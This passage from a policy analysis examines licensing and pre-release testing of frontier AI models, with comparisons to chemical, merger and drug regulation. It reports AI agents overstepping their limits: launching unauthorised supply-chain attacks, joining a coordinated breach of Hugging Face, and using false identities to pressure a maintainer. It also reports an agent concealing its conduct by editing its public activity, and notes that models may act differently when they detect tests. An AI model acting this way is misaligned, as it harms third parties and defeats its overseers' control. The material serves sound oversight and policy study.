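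Under the Hawley and Blumenthal bill, testers would estimate the likelihood of an "adverse AI incident", a term that covers both help for a foreign adversary's weapons and a significant erosion of "healthy labor markets". Experts might agree on a test for the first, but it's hard to imagine one for the second that an official could apply to a model before anyone had used it.

Supporters can reply that a standard need not cover everything. An office could refuse only models that give substantial help with biological weapons or large cyberattacks, and license the rest. China's pass marks show that a state can set a numerical standard and apply it, but also that the standard may measure the wrong thing. Daniel Ho of Stanford, who co-wrote the Guha paper, accepts that testing before deployment is important but told lawmakers that it "is not enough" without reports of what happens afterwards.

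Guha and colleagues also doubt that governments have the expertise. If models needed approval, a shortage of reviewers would keep harmless ones off the market. Developers could fund more staff through fees, as they will in New York, but the regulator would still have to hire people whom AI labs can pay far more. Hawley and Blumenthal's choice of the Department of Energy helps a little, because the department already has supercomputers and employs scientists who work on national security.

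### Large firms and falling costs

A licence application costs roughly the same whether a company has a million customers or none, so licensing favours companies that already have lawyers and testers. Critics became more suspicious when OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called for an agency to license the most capable models at a Senate hearing in May 2023. Large developers no longer call for licensing consistently. By June 2026, OpenAI was objecting to the government's role in the launch of GPT-5.6.

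A high threshold addresses much of this objection, because a company that can afford to train a model with 10^26 operations can also afford to apply for approval. Sanders and Casar's lower threshold protects smaller companies less, and either threshold will exempt fewer of them as computing gets cheaper.

In *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* (2023), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that licensing is not feasible because the methods are widely known and the cost of building a model with any given ability keeps falling. To keep that ability out of unlicensed hands, a government would eventually have to police ordinary computers around the world. They think licensing is also ineffective because it would leave a few companies supplying everyone, so one flaw in a popular model would affect thousands of products at once.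 They would instead put the effort into defending likely targets of attack.

Anthropic's tests of Fable 5 against a Chinese model and others support the first part of this. But approval can be useful even if it only delays the spread of a capability. If a licence keeps the capability out of general circulation for a year, software companies can use that year to fix the flaws the model finds. This works better for software than for biology, where a year may not be enough to develop and stockpile a vaccine. It also works only if the licensed developers are well ahead of everyone else.

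Sanders accepts that a national rule isn't enough. His bill would direct the new department to seek international agreements with the State Department's help, which he compares to President Reagan's nuclear treaty with the Soviet Union. Without an agreement, foreign developers could catch up during the pause, which would make a later licensing system less useful.

Many groups that want strict rules don't call for approval before release. The Alliance for Secure AI praised Sanders and Casar for taking superintelligence seriously but called for "a more measured approach". In a 16 September letter to the Senate, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation, it and 19 other organisations asked for binding safety standards set by the government and mandatory independent audits, but not for licences. If Congress adopted these proposals, officials would have to agree on a standard and learn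 to check models against it. A later Congress that wanted to require approval could then use that standard.

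## Whether a check at release catches the danger

Even with an agreed standard and enough reviewers, officials could miss a dangerous model by checking it at the wrong time. A rule tied to release assumes that tests can show what a model will do, that little harm happens before release, and that people afterwards use much the same model that officials examined. The evidence from 2026 is mixed on the first assumption and mostly against the other two.

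### What testers found

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) often gets access to models before launch. It measures their hacking ability by having an AI agent, a model that works through many steps on its own, try to break into a simulated network called a "cyber range". In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a range called The Last Ones, which had a built-in weakness, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*.

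*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026) explains that AISI's ranges in that test had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off an alert, so the model might fail against a well-defended network. But its results were still improving at 100 million tokens, the largest budget AISI tried, so it might also do better with more computing power. AISI later found that raising such budgets changes how capable a model appears and how fast the field seems to advance.

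AISI then spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, with the security company SpecterOps. It simulates the network of a company doing sensitive research and has no deliberate way in. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design and found no complete route to the target, an administrator account's password hash. AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would reach the target, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

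Two models succeeded, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed. GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, failed every time. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives a median of 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, and 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November. OpenAI released it in the middle of the month, and AISI published the results on 1 December. Four days were enough because AISI could run many copies at once and the result was clear. They would not have been enough if AISI had needed to redesign the test after seeing the first results. The 30 days in the June order or the American AI Security Act would help in that case, but a month is still short compared with the five months AISI needed to build the range.

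The results also showed what GPT-6 Astra could do, which had been on sale for almost three months. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security-testing company Irregular, had reached the milder conclusion that the model consistently found and exploited serious vulnerabilities, but that its abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". Both findings may be correct, since a target can be hardened in many ways, but an official who had read only Irregular's paper would have underestimated what Astra could do on AISI's range.

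AISI's result could overstate or understate the danger. A misconfigured router let the models reach internal servers that AISI had meant to keep off limits, though the models had no passwords. Nobody was defending the network, AISI had switched off one of Windows' main protections, and OpenAI's safeguards against hacking were off too. But a larger budget or a human helper might have made the models more effective, and AISI called its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' British cybersecurity test*. Peter Haigh of the NCSC warned against reading the findings as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation.

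METR has also run short of hard enough tests. It rates models by how long the tasks they can complete would take a skilled person, and in May 2026 it said that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. Mythos Preview had already reached that level.

### Predicting what a model will do

Testing what a model will choose to do is harder than testing what it can do. Before GPT-6 Astra's release, AISI tested whether it would attack targets it wasn't authorised to attack. The test ran entirely in a simulation, with OpenAI's cyber classifiers (filters that block hacking) switched off. According to Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain*, testers gave the model a summary of earlier failed attempts at a task. In some runs, the model then picked a piece of outside software, wrote malicious code for it, and invented people to submit the code and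 vouch for it.

Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 never completed the attack, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of its attempts and Astra in 29.2%. Astra often asked for permission first, and it sometimes treated an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement as approval. When AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope, Astra still occasionally carried out the full attack.

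By contrast, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported that Astra was better than Sol at staying within its authorised scope. OpenAI ran Astra on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks in a simulation and found about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as with Sol. This test and AISI's probably measured different things, since most coding tasks give a model little reason to attack anyone, while AISI's scenario gave it a hard goal and a history of failure. A regulator deciding on 2 September whether to allow Astra's release would have had to judge which test was closer to how customers would use it.

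A check at release would also have needed both results. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* points out that OpenAI described the outside testers' findings in the system card but left them out of its launch announcement. Six days after the launch, OpenAI added a caution to the card that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

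A model may also behave differently if it detects that it is being tested, which AISI names as the main limitation of its Astra results. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, concluded more generally that performance in pre-deployment tests does not reliably predict how useful or risky a model will be in real use.

Some problems turn up only after release, when many more people are looking. Anthropic launched Fable 5 after thousands of hours of attempts to break its safeguards, and within days Amazon's researchers had found a way past them. In 2025 CAISI, the US government's testing body, had early access to OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user, but did its security testing on the released version, where it found two new vulnerabilities. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and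 UK AISI* (2025), the testers at first thought nobody could exploit these vulnerabilities, but after combining them with a trick that hijacks the AI itself, they could take over a user's session about half the time.

AISI's first Frontier AI Trends Report, published in December 2025, covers two years of tests in which its testers found a way around the safeguards of every system they examined. But the time they needed to find a general bypass rose from minutes to several hours between two generations of models, according to the UK's Department for Science, Innovation & Technology. Better safeguards therefore make a short review less informative, because testers who find nothing in an afternoon might have found a bypass with another day.

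Testing has also stopped a release. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, Reuters reported, citing the *Wall Street Journal*. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra about seven weeks later. The case shows that tests can find a serious problem while there is still time to act on it. But OpenAI itself found the problem and decided to shelve the model, so the case supports testing before release more than it supports a legal duty.

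These cases suggest that tests are much better at proving danger than at proving safety. If a model breaks into Zero Energy in all 12 attempts, officials have evidence they can act on, but 12 failures show only that it failed on that range, with that budget and those tools. This makes a power to block a release on evidence of danger easier to justify than a rule that developers must prove their models safe, because tests can't yet provide that proof.

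### Harm before release

The July break-in at Hugging Face began during OpenAI's own test of an unreleased model, before any rule tied to release would have applied. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought their main aim was to understand how the test was scored.

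Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July. OpenAI worked out four days later that its own agents had probably carried it out. Even a duty to report loss of control would have helped little during those four days, because OpenAI didn't know it had anything to report.

Anthropic disclosed at the end of July that Claude models had entered the systems of three organisations during its own security tests. A testing environment run by an outside company was mistakenly connected to the open internet. Anadolu Agency reported that the incidents went back to April and involved Claude Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model, and that a malicious software package from Mythos 5 had run on 15 systems. In September, Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, confirmed that an OpenAI agent had broken into the country's Medicare statistics portal and opened non-public files.

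Testers outside the companies can cause the same trouble. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute ran a hacking challenge 122 times with seven models in July. It had left internet access on and switched the developers' cyber classifiers off, as was normal practice, to measure the models' full ability. In 10 runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

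In the worst case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. It researched the maintainers, created several false identities and used them to press one maintainer to accept the code. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code. This activity began on 25 July, and AISI noticed only on the 28th, when its security team saw data leaving through the anonymity network Tor. The team stopped every run within an hour. AISI found no resulting harm, but said that in several cases harm had been narrowly avoided and that this had depended on a person being alert.

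Both models had been released by then, Mythos 5 to Anthropic's partners in June and Sol for general sale. But nobody could buy them in the form AISI was testing, with the classifiers off. This is a problem for mandatory testing, because testers have to remove a model's safeguards to find out the worst it can do, and the more realistic the test, the more damage it may do if it goes wrong. AISI had known about this risk and accepted it for weaker models, and it admits that it did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved.

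It has since tightened its controls on internet access and is introducing live monitoring of tests. It ran Zero Energy with the internet off, Mathur says in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. A statute that requires government tests should set similar rules for the testers. Otherwise the statute could lead to more dangerous experiments without ensuring that they are contained.

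Release still matters. A company can stop its own agents, as AISI did within an hour, and it knows roughly who is using them. After release, thousands of strangers can try to misuse the model, and if the developer has published the parameters, no one can stop them. A check at release suits that danger reasonably well, but it comes too late for a model that causes harm on its own while its developer is still training, testing or using it.

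OpenAI now treats internal use as a stage that needs its own check. After deciding that Astra might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in its safety framework, it required the model to pass an alignment evaluation before staff could use it internally. It then restricted the model's use for an initial period. Automated monitors now alert people who can stop the work. OpenAI says that models this capable need safeguards "both during development and before deployment".

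### Which laws reach internal use

California's SB 53 defines deploying a model as making it available to a third party for use, copying, modification or combination with other software, so a developer's own use does not count. The law covers internal use in two ways. A large developer must explain in its published framework how it manages catastrophic risk from using its own models, and it must send the state regular summaries, a duty listed in National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). These documents tell officials something about how a company thinks about the risk, but an attack as short as the one on Hugging Face, which lasted about three days, could be over before the next summary arrives.

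The EU AI Act's duties apply mainly to models placed on the EU market. The Act's recitals, which guide its interpretation, exclude a model that a company uses only for internal processes, if those processes aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. This exclusion might or might not cover an unreleased model that a company used to write the code for its next product. Because of the two-week notice, the European Commission would still often know that a large model existed.

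The proposed federal American AI Security Act would apply only before a first release or after a substantial modification. Representative Ted Lieu and a Republican co-sponsor introduced another federal bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face breach, but the bill might not cover that breach. According to Broadband Breakfast, it covers systems that an operator offers to third parties, and an incident counts only if it happens "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing".

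The second exclusion exists because red-teaming means deliberately provoking a model into dangerous behaviour. If every success counted as an incident, officials would get many reports about tests that had worked, and companies would have a reason to test less. But the exclusion could end once an agent touches a system whose owner hasn't agreed to take part. The developer would then have to report it, whatever the exercise was called.

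Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan went further in the Great American AI Act, the June draft from which the FRONTIER Act grew. Their draft would have required large developers' frameworks to cover decisions about internal use, much as the state laws do, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders could also cover internal use, but the Hugging Face breach would have been hard to fit into the act's definition of an imminent catastrophic risk, since a court would want to know how the breach threatened 50 lives or $1 billion in property.

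Among these proposals, only Dario Amodei's would delay a particular internal use. Developers would wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build its successor. The wait might give researchers time to notice that the model tends to exceed its instructions, but the evaluation that led to the Hugging Face breach could have gone ahead during that time.

Extending approval to all internal use would be very difficult. Developers save many versions of a model during training and try out many of them, so officials would face far more decisions than at release. Requiring standing safeguards, such as isolation and live monitoring, from the moment a model can use tools would be more practical, along with prompt reports if it escapes. AISI drew a similar lesson from its own work, that containment should not rely on the model to stay within its limits.

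### When a changed model needs a new check

Less than four weeks after GPT-6 Astra's release, OpenAI added an appendix to the system card about "dots", always-on agents that run on the same model. An agent that works all day without supervision raises different risks from a chatbot that answers a question and stops, even if both use the same parameters. Whether deploying a released model in a new way should trigger a new notice or review depends on what counts as a substantial modification under the law.

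SB 53 does not define substantial modification and leaves the definition to each large developer's framework. The drafters of the Great American AI Act apparently saw this as a gap, since Rep. Trahan's office lists "substantial modification" among the draft's defined terms. The American AI Security Act uses the same phrase. MeriTalk's coverage of that bill mentions no definition, though the Commerce Department could supply one in its regulations.

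The European Commission has set a computing threshold for modified models, but it applies only to companies other than the original developer. Such a company takes on a provider's responsibilities for the model it modifies if it uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. For Llama 3.1-405B, which took about 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train, the threshold is about 1.3 × 10^25.

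The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) handles updates to medical AI more flexibly. Normally a manufacturer needs a new submission for a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Since 2022 the law has let the FDA approve a "predetermined change control plan" along with the device. In the plan, the manufacturer lists the changes it expects to make, explains how it will make and test each one, and assesses the risks. A company whose software looks for tumours in scans could plan to retrain it every year on new images and release the new version only if it misses no more tumours than the old one. As long as the company follows the plan, it doesn't have to apply again.

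The four rules give quite different answers when applied to common changes.

| Change | SB 53 | European Commission's approach | American AI Security Act | FDA-style change plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small fine-tune by the developer | New report only if the developer's own criteria require it | Same model, no new notice | Depends on a definition not yet reported | Allowed if planned and if it passes the agreed tests |
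| New tool connection | Probably no new report, since the model is unchanged | Same model, but the risk report may need an update | Unclear | Allowed if planned and tested |
| Removed safeguard | Probably no new report, but possibly a breach of the developer's framework | Same model, but the risk report may need an update | Unclear | New application |
| Another company's adaptation of open weights | No duty unless that company itself trained a frontier model | A new provider only above one third of the original compute | Unclear who would have to file | The adapting company would generally need its own approval |

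*A small fine-tune.* Fine-tuning means training a finished model a little more, usually on a narrow set of examples. Suppose a developer fine-tunes Llama 3.1-405B on 10 million tokens. By the usual formula this takes

6 × (405 × 10^9) × 10^7 ≈ 2.4 × 10^19 operations,

which is about half a million times below the Commission's line for outside companies. Most fine-tunes of this size do nothing worse than change a chatbot's tone. But a small one can also undo a safeguard. AISI studied protein-design models whose developers had left dangerous biological data out of the training, and reported in October that this worked but was "not necessarily durable against fine-tuning". The amount of computing is therefore a poor guide to whether a change is dangerous.

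A developer might give a chatbot access to email, a bank account or the open internet without changing the model's parameters. This access can matter a lot. In AISI's July incident, the agents could reach real people only through the internet connection. On a literal reading of SB 53, the developer owes no new report because it has not modified its model. The EU's Code of Practice deals with this better, because signatories must update their risk report when a model's abilities change materially, and the Code gives access to additional tools as an example.

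A developer could remove a safeguard after release, for example by turning off a classifier because customers complain that it blocks harmless requests. If Anthropic had removed Fable 5's safeguards after release, the public would have been using something close to Mythos 5, which Anthropic supplied only to selected partners. Under SB 53, this might count as a broken promise if Anthropic had committed to the safeguards in its framework, but it is less clear that it would count as modifying the model. Under the FDA's approach, a manufacturer could hardly plan in advance to remove a protection that its approval depended on.

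*Another company's adaptation.* When a developer publishes a model's parameters, any company can change the model and offer its own version. The National Law Review's summary of SB 53 defines a frontier developer as someone who has trained or begun to train a frontier model, so a company that only fine-tunes someone else's model would have no duties under the law. The original developer hasn't modified the model, so neither company has to report on the version people are using. In the EU, the adapting company falls under the Act's duties for model providers only if its changes use more than a third of the computing used to train the original model, and stripping out safeguards takes far less.

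This gap will matter more as open models improve. In July AISI reported that two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the lag had been six to ten months. Haigh expects that at some point in 2027 open-weight models will be able to do what the Astra models did on Zero Energy.

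A better definition would cover any change that could alter the results of the safety tests the developer relied on. It would include the new tool and the removed classifier but exclude a fine-tune for tone. But somebody would have to judge the effect of every change, and a developer in a hurry to launch will tend to underestimate it.

An FDA-style plan would reduce this problem by settling many of the judgements in advance. For instance, a developer and a regulator could agree that the developer will rerun a set of hacking and biology tests after every fine-tune, and can release the update at once if no score rises by more than an agreed amount. Connecting the model to a new kind of tool, or removing a safeguard, would need a new review. Under a law like the American AI Security Act, routine updates could then skip the 30-day wait, and officials could spend their time on the other updates.

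Such plans are harder to write for general-purpose models. The FDA can say what counts as worse performance in tumour software because it knows the software is meant to find tumours. Nobody can list everything a general model is for, and as AISI's experience with Zero Energy showed, the agreed tests may be out of date within months. The plan would need to expire, perhaps after six months, and the developer and the regulator would then have to choose new tests. It also wouldn't cover a stranger who downloads the parameters, since that person has no plan and no reason to ask for one.

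## What notice and approval have done in other industries

US regulators have decades of experience with similar rules for chemicals, mergers, drug trials and medical devices. Their records show how long reviews take in practice and whether notice requirements tend to become approval requirements. The records are less useful for estimating how much harm reviews prevent, because nobody can count the injuries that a product would have caused if it had gone on sale.

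### New chemicals and missed deadlines

Under the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, a company that wants to make a new chemical must notify the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) 90 days in advance. Until 2016, the company could start production when the 90 days ended unless the agency had found an unreasonable risk and acted on it. In June 2016, Congress changed the law to require an EPA finding on every new chemical before production can start. If the agency misses its deadline, it must refund the filing fee, according to EPA's *Day 90 Report* (2016), but the company must still wait for the finding.

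The change is close to a natural experiment because the 90-day period stayed the same. Under the old law, EPA made a risk finding on about 20% of new chemicals and let the other 80% go to market without one, according to EPA's *Statistics for the New Chemicals Program under TSCA*. Most companies could therefore plan on a 90-day wait. *EPA Chemical Reviews* (2023), a Government Accountability Office audit for Congress, found that EPA typically met the 90-day limit less than 10% of the time in reviews completed from 2017 through 2022. National Law Review reports that there were 1,163 of these reviews and that they took 181 days or more between 53% and 90% of the time. EPA is supposed to take at most 180 days, but it often gets the applicant's permission to take longer, according to Bloomberg Law's *Trump’s EPA to Expand Actions to Speed New Chemical Reviews*.

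The old system was slower than the 90-day rule suggests. A company could agree to suspend the review period, and had good reason to if EPA was considering restrictions. When the law changed, EPA had 334 notices pending, and companies had already agreed to suspensions for 199 of them. That share overstates how common suspensions were, because suspended cases stayed pending longer than others.

EPA told the auditors that it missed deadlines mainly because it had too few staff. The new law had increased its workload about fivefold. A staff shortage now delays chemicals' entry to the market, whereas before 2016 it let them through without much scrutiny.

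Industry and environmental groups blame each other for the queue. The American Chemistry Council, a trade association, counts 416 of 453 chemicals past the 90-day deadline and 307 that have waited more than a year. The Environmental Defense Fund argues in *Myths and facts on TSCA's case review and reauthorization timelines* that companies cause most of the delays. On 1 April 2025, EPA had 427 notices pending, and 136 of them, about a third, were waiting for the company to send information or sign an order. Including applications for exemptions, the agency had 564 cases. That total had hardly changed by June 2026, when it was 571, according to the law firm Beveridge & Diamond's *TSCA Mid-Year Update* (2026).

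The reviews change what companies may sell. Between June 2016 and April 2025, EPA allowed 777 chemicals onto the market without restrictions and 1,001 with restrictions. It kept only 23 off the market, at least until further testing, and a federal appeals court later threw out nine of those decisions. Companies withdrew another 466 notices. EPA's *New Chemical Program Statistics Prior to June 22, 2016* lists 589 premanufacture notices for fiscal 2015 and 48 consent orders, which limit how a company may make or use a chemical. EPA now restricts a much larger share of new chemicals, though these figures can't show how many illnesses that has prevented.

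Companies also file far fewer notices, only 167 in fiscal 2024. The delays may not be to blame, since the sharpest fall, from 371 to 178, came in fiscal 2019, just after EPA raised the standard filing fee from $2,500 to $16,000. GAO's *New Chemicals Program* (2025) draws on interviews with 19 manufacturers, a sample too small to represent the industry. Sixteen reported delays, and six said that slow reviews favoured chemicals already on sale. If they are right, delay also carries a safety risk, because most of the roughly 86,000 chemicals on EPA's list have never been evaluated for serious risk.

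The comparison with AI is weak in two respects. EPA often has no test results for a new chemical and has to estimate its effects from similar substances, whereas officials with access to a model can run it. A chemical may also sell for decades, so a year's delay takes up a small part of its commercial life, but it would take up much more of a frontier model's.

### Why merger review has stayed a notice system

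Before 1976, companies could complete a merger before antitrust officials had time to examine it. Courts were often unwilling to break up the combined company afterwards, even if the merger had been illegal. Congress passed the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act so that officials could act while the companies were still separate. Supporters of a waiting period for AI similarly argue that officials should be able to act before a developer publishes a model's parameters, because publication is hard to reverse.

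Companies planning a large enough merger or acquisition must notify the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Department of Justice (DOJ), then usually wait 30 days. If officials want to look more closely, they issue a "second request" for documents and data. Once both companies have substantially complied, officials get 30 more days. After that, the companies may close the deal unless the government acts to stop them.

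Companies reported 2,006 deals in fiscal 2025, according to the FTC and DOJ's *Hart-Scott-Rodino Annual Report for Fiscal Year 2025*. One of the agencies opened an initial investigation into about 9.7% of the 1,944 deals eligible for a second request, and they issued 41 second requests, or 2.1%. The share receiving second requests has ranged from 1.6% to 3.0% over ten years. So the wait has stayed short for nearly everyone for half a century, and a deal can still go ahead if the agencies don't respond before the wait ends.

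Officials can still slow the system without a change in the law. Companies may ask them to end the 30-day wait early if a deal is plainly harmless. The agencies granted 1,107 of the 1,507 requests on deals filed in fiscal 2019, but five of 1,345 in fiscal 2022. An AI bill could avoid this by stating when officials must end the wait early.

Most of the burden comes from the second request. According to Mondaq's *Recent Significant Federal Merger Enforcement Developments* (2026), complying can cost millions of dollars in legal fees, and the second 30-day period doesn't begin until the companies have complied. In July 2026 the Justice Department said it would go back to asking first for the documents most likely to settle its concerns.

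The FTC has also been fighting in court over how much information it can require in the initial filing. In February 2025 it introduced a much longer form, because it and the Justice Department thought the nearly 50-year-old one collected too little information about modern deals. A federal judge in Texas struck down the new form on 12 February 2026. He held that the FTC had exceeded its authority and had not shown that the form's benefits reasonably outweighed its costs, as Greenberg Traurig's *Denying FTC Request, Fifth Circuit Ends Stay* explains. The FTC itself estimated that the new form cost three times as much to complete as the old one.

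The appeals court refused to suspend the ruling, so the old form is back in use. The appeal is on hold until 31 December while officials decide what to do, according to National Law Review's *Companies Affected by Massive Mergers*. Mondaq's *US M&A Activity* (2026) reports that they hope to propose a new rule by the end of the year. The American AI Security Act would leave Commerce to write the detailed rules for covered models, so a court could block those rules too. Congress could reduce that risk by listing in the statute what a developer must hand over.

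Companies can also arrange deals to stay under the threshold. The medical-device maker Edwards Lifesciences bought JC Medical for just under the $119.5 million reporting limit and agreed to invest $25 million in Genesis MedTech. The government claimed that the investment was part of the price. Edwards and Genesis settled for $12 million without admitting wrongdoing, and a federal court entered the judgment in November 2026. It was the largest penalty ever for failing to file. An AI developer could likewise stop training just short of 10^26 operations.

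Merger officials can clear 98% of deals quickly because they know the warning signs. A filing shows which products the two companies both sell, and courts have spent more than a century working out when that matters. Nobody can yet pick out the most dangerous 2% of AI models from paperwork. Mergers can also be challenged after regulators clear them. After federal regulators cleared Paramount's purchase of Warner Bros. Discovery, several states sued, and Paramount agreed to wait until as late as June 2027 while a judge considers the case. Even after a deal closes, a court can sometimes order the companies to run their businesses separately, but it can't reverse the release of a model whose parameters thousands of people have downloaded.

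### Drug trials and medical devices

A company that wants to test a new drug on people in the United States first files an application with the FDA. The trial may begin 30 days later unless the agency imposes a "clinical hold". It can do so if the trial would expose volunteers to unreasonable risk, or if the application contains too little information to judge the risk. The FDA physicians Larissa Lapteva and Anne Pariser found in a 2016 study that the agency had put about 9% of one year's new applications on hold.

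This system seems the most promising of the four to copy. The regulator has a short deadline, and the trial can start if it doesn't respond, but a company gains nothing by submitting too little information. The American AI Security Act, as reported, has no clear rule to ensure this, so a developer could benefit from running few tests.

Drug trials are more like a limited release to selected partners than a public launch. A first trial usually involves a few dozen volunteers who have agreed to the risk, and doctors can stop giving them the drug. But a model released to a few partners might attack the computer of someone who never agreed to the risk.

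Medical device regulation began with a similar system, which became stricter. In 1976 Congress required makers of most moderate-risk devices to notify the FDA 90 days before selling them. The filing is still called a premarket notification, or 510(k), but since a 1990 amendment manufacturers have had to wait for an FDA order finding the device "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale. The highest-risk devices generally need full approval, which requires scientific evidence that the device is safe and effective.

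The FDA handles roughly 3,000 notifications and a few dozen full applications a year. It aims to decide on notifications in an average of 112 days, including the time manufacturers spend answering questions, and on full applications in 285 days. In fiscal 2026 the standard fee was about $26,000 for a notification and $579,000 for a full application.

Notification, the cheaper route, compares a new medical device only with an earlier one, which can let small differences add up over successive devices. DePuy's ASR metal hip implant reached the US market this way, and the company recalled it in 2010 after too many patients needed repeat surgery. Diana Zuckerman, Paul Brown and Steven Nissen reported in 2011 that 71% of the devices in the most serious recalls between 2005 and 2009 had come through notification, and 19% through full approval. Far more devices use the notification route, so this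 doesn't mean that each one was more likely to fail.

A rule that let an AI developer skip a full review by pointing to an earlier model would have the same flaw, probably in a worse form. The new hip was meant to do the same job as the old one, but developers build a new frontier model to do things the last one couldn't, and officials most need to examine those abilities.

### The dispute over drug approval

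The United States also approved new drugs by default at first. Under a 1938 law, a company could sell a new drug 60 days after applying unless the FDA objected. When the Merrell company applied in 1960 to sell the sedative thalidomide, an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, kept declaring the application incomplete, which restarted the 60 days each time. She still had not accepted it in late 1961, when doctors abroad linked the drug to severe birth defects. Thalidomide harmed more than 10,000 children worldwide, but only a small number in the United States, where Merrell had given it to doctors for trials.

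A waiting period is easy to abuse if the regulator can restart it, but Kelsey used that power to prevent a disaster. Congress responded in 1962 by requiring companies to prove that a drug works and barring its sale until the FDA approved it.

The economist Sam Peltzman criticized the 1962 law in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973). After it passed, the number of new drugs fell from about 40 a year to about 16. Peltzman used data from before 1962 to predict how many drugs companies would have introduced without the law, and blamed the law for the difference. He also tracked prescriptions for new drugs over time, reasoning that doctors would stop prescribing drugs that didn't work, and found little sign that the law had removed many bad ones. He estimated that patients' net loss from the law was equivalent to a 5% to 10% tax on prescriptions.

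Other economists, including Thomas McGuire, Richard Nelson and Thomas Spavins, challenged his method. His use of prescriptions is the weakest step, since a doctor whose patient recovers often can't tell whether the drug was responsible. The FDA reviewed drugs it had allowed onto the market between 1938 and 1962. By 1984 it had judged 1,051 of 3,443 products ineffective, including many that doctors had been prescribing for years.

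The fall in new drugs also had other causes. A 1978 study by Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Glenn Thomas found that new drugs per dollar of research dropped about sixfold in the United States during the 1960s, but also about threefold in Britain, which had milder rules. Peltzman was probably right that the law reduced innovation, but it's hard to accept his view that patients got almost nothing in return.

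Some later evidence of the benefits comes from drugs that failed. The FDA's *22 Case Studies Where Phase 2 and Phase 3 Trials Had Divergent Results* (2017) describes 22 products that looked promising in mid-sized trials. In the larger trials that approval usually requires, 14 did not work as hoped, one was unsafe, and seven had both problems. Without the larger trials, companies might have sold some of these products for years.

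Unlike Peltzman's work, research on review times supports the conclusion that officials can keep a strict standard and apply it faster. Starting in 1992, drug companies paid fees that let the FDA hire more reviewers and commit to deadlines. Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that the quicker access had saved the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, and that unsafe drugs approved under the new system had caused the loss of at most 56,000.

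But deadlines have risks too. Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn found the same year that drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline were more likely to have serious safety problems later. FDA staff disputed their data. If the finding is right, a firm 30-day limit on AI reviews might lead to some hasty clearances just before the deadline.

A drug trial measures whether patients with one disease get better, but a general-purpose model has no single job to test. This is part of why Carpenter and Ezell doubted that approval would suit frontier AI. A dangerous drug mostly hurts the people who take it, whereas a model that helps someone make a weapon hurts people who never used it. When a good drug is delayed, some patients die who would have lived. A month's delay to a new chatbot is much less serious for most people, though it could matter to a hospital trying to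 fix a software flaw before criminals find it.

In three of these systems, Congress first let companies go ahead if officials said nothing, then later made them wait for an answer. It made this change for drugs in 1962, devices in 1990 and chemicals in 2016. Mergers and drug trials can still go ahead if officials say nothing. This history gives some support to the fear that notification is a first step towards licensing, although each change required a new statute.

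### What a wait would cost an AI developer

Epoch AI combines many test scores into a single capability index. The median model to reach the top stays there for about 49 days, and a 30-day wait is about 61% of that time. The wait can also be compared with the lag of open models, which trail the best closed ones by roughly four months.

| Wait | Share of a seven-week lead | Share of a four-month lag |
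|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 61% | 25% |
| 45 days | 92% | 37% |
| 60 days | 122% | 49% |
| 181 days, as in many chemical reviews | 369% | 148% |

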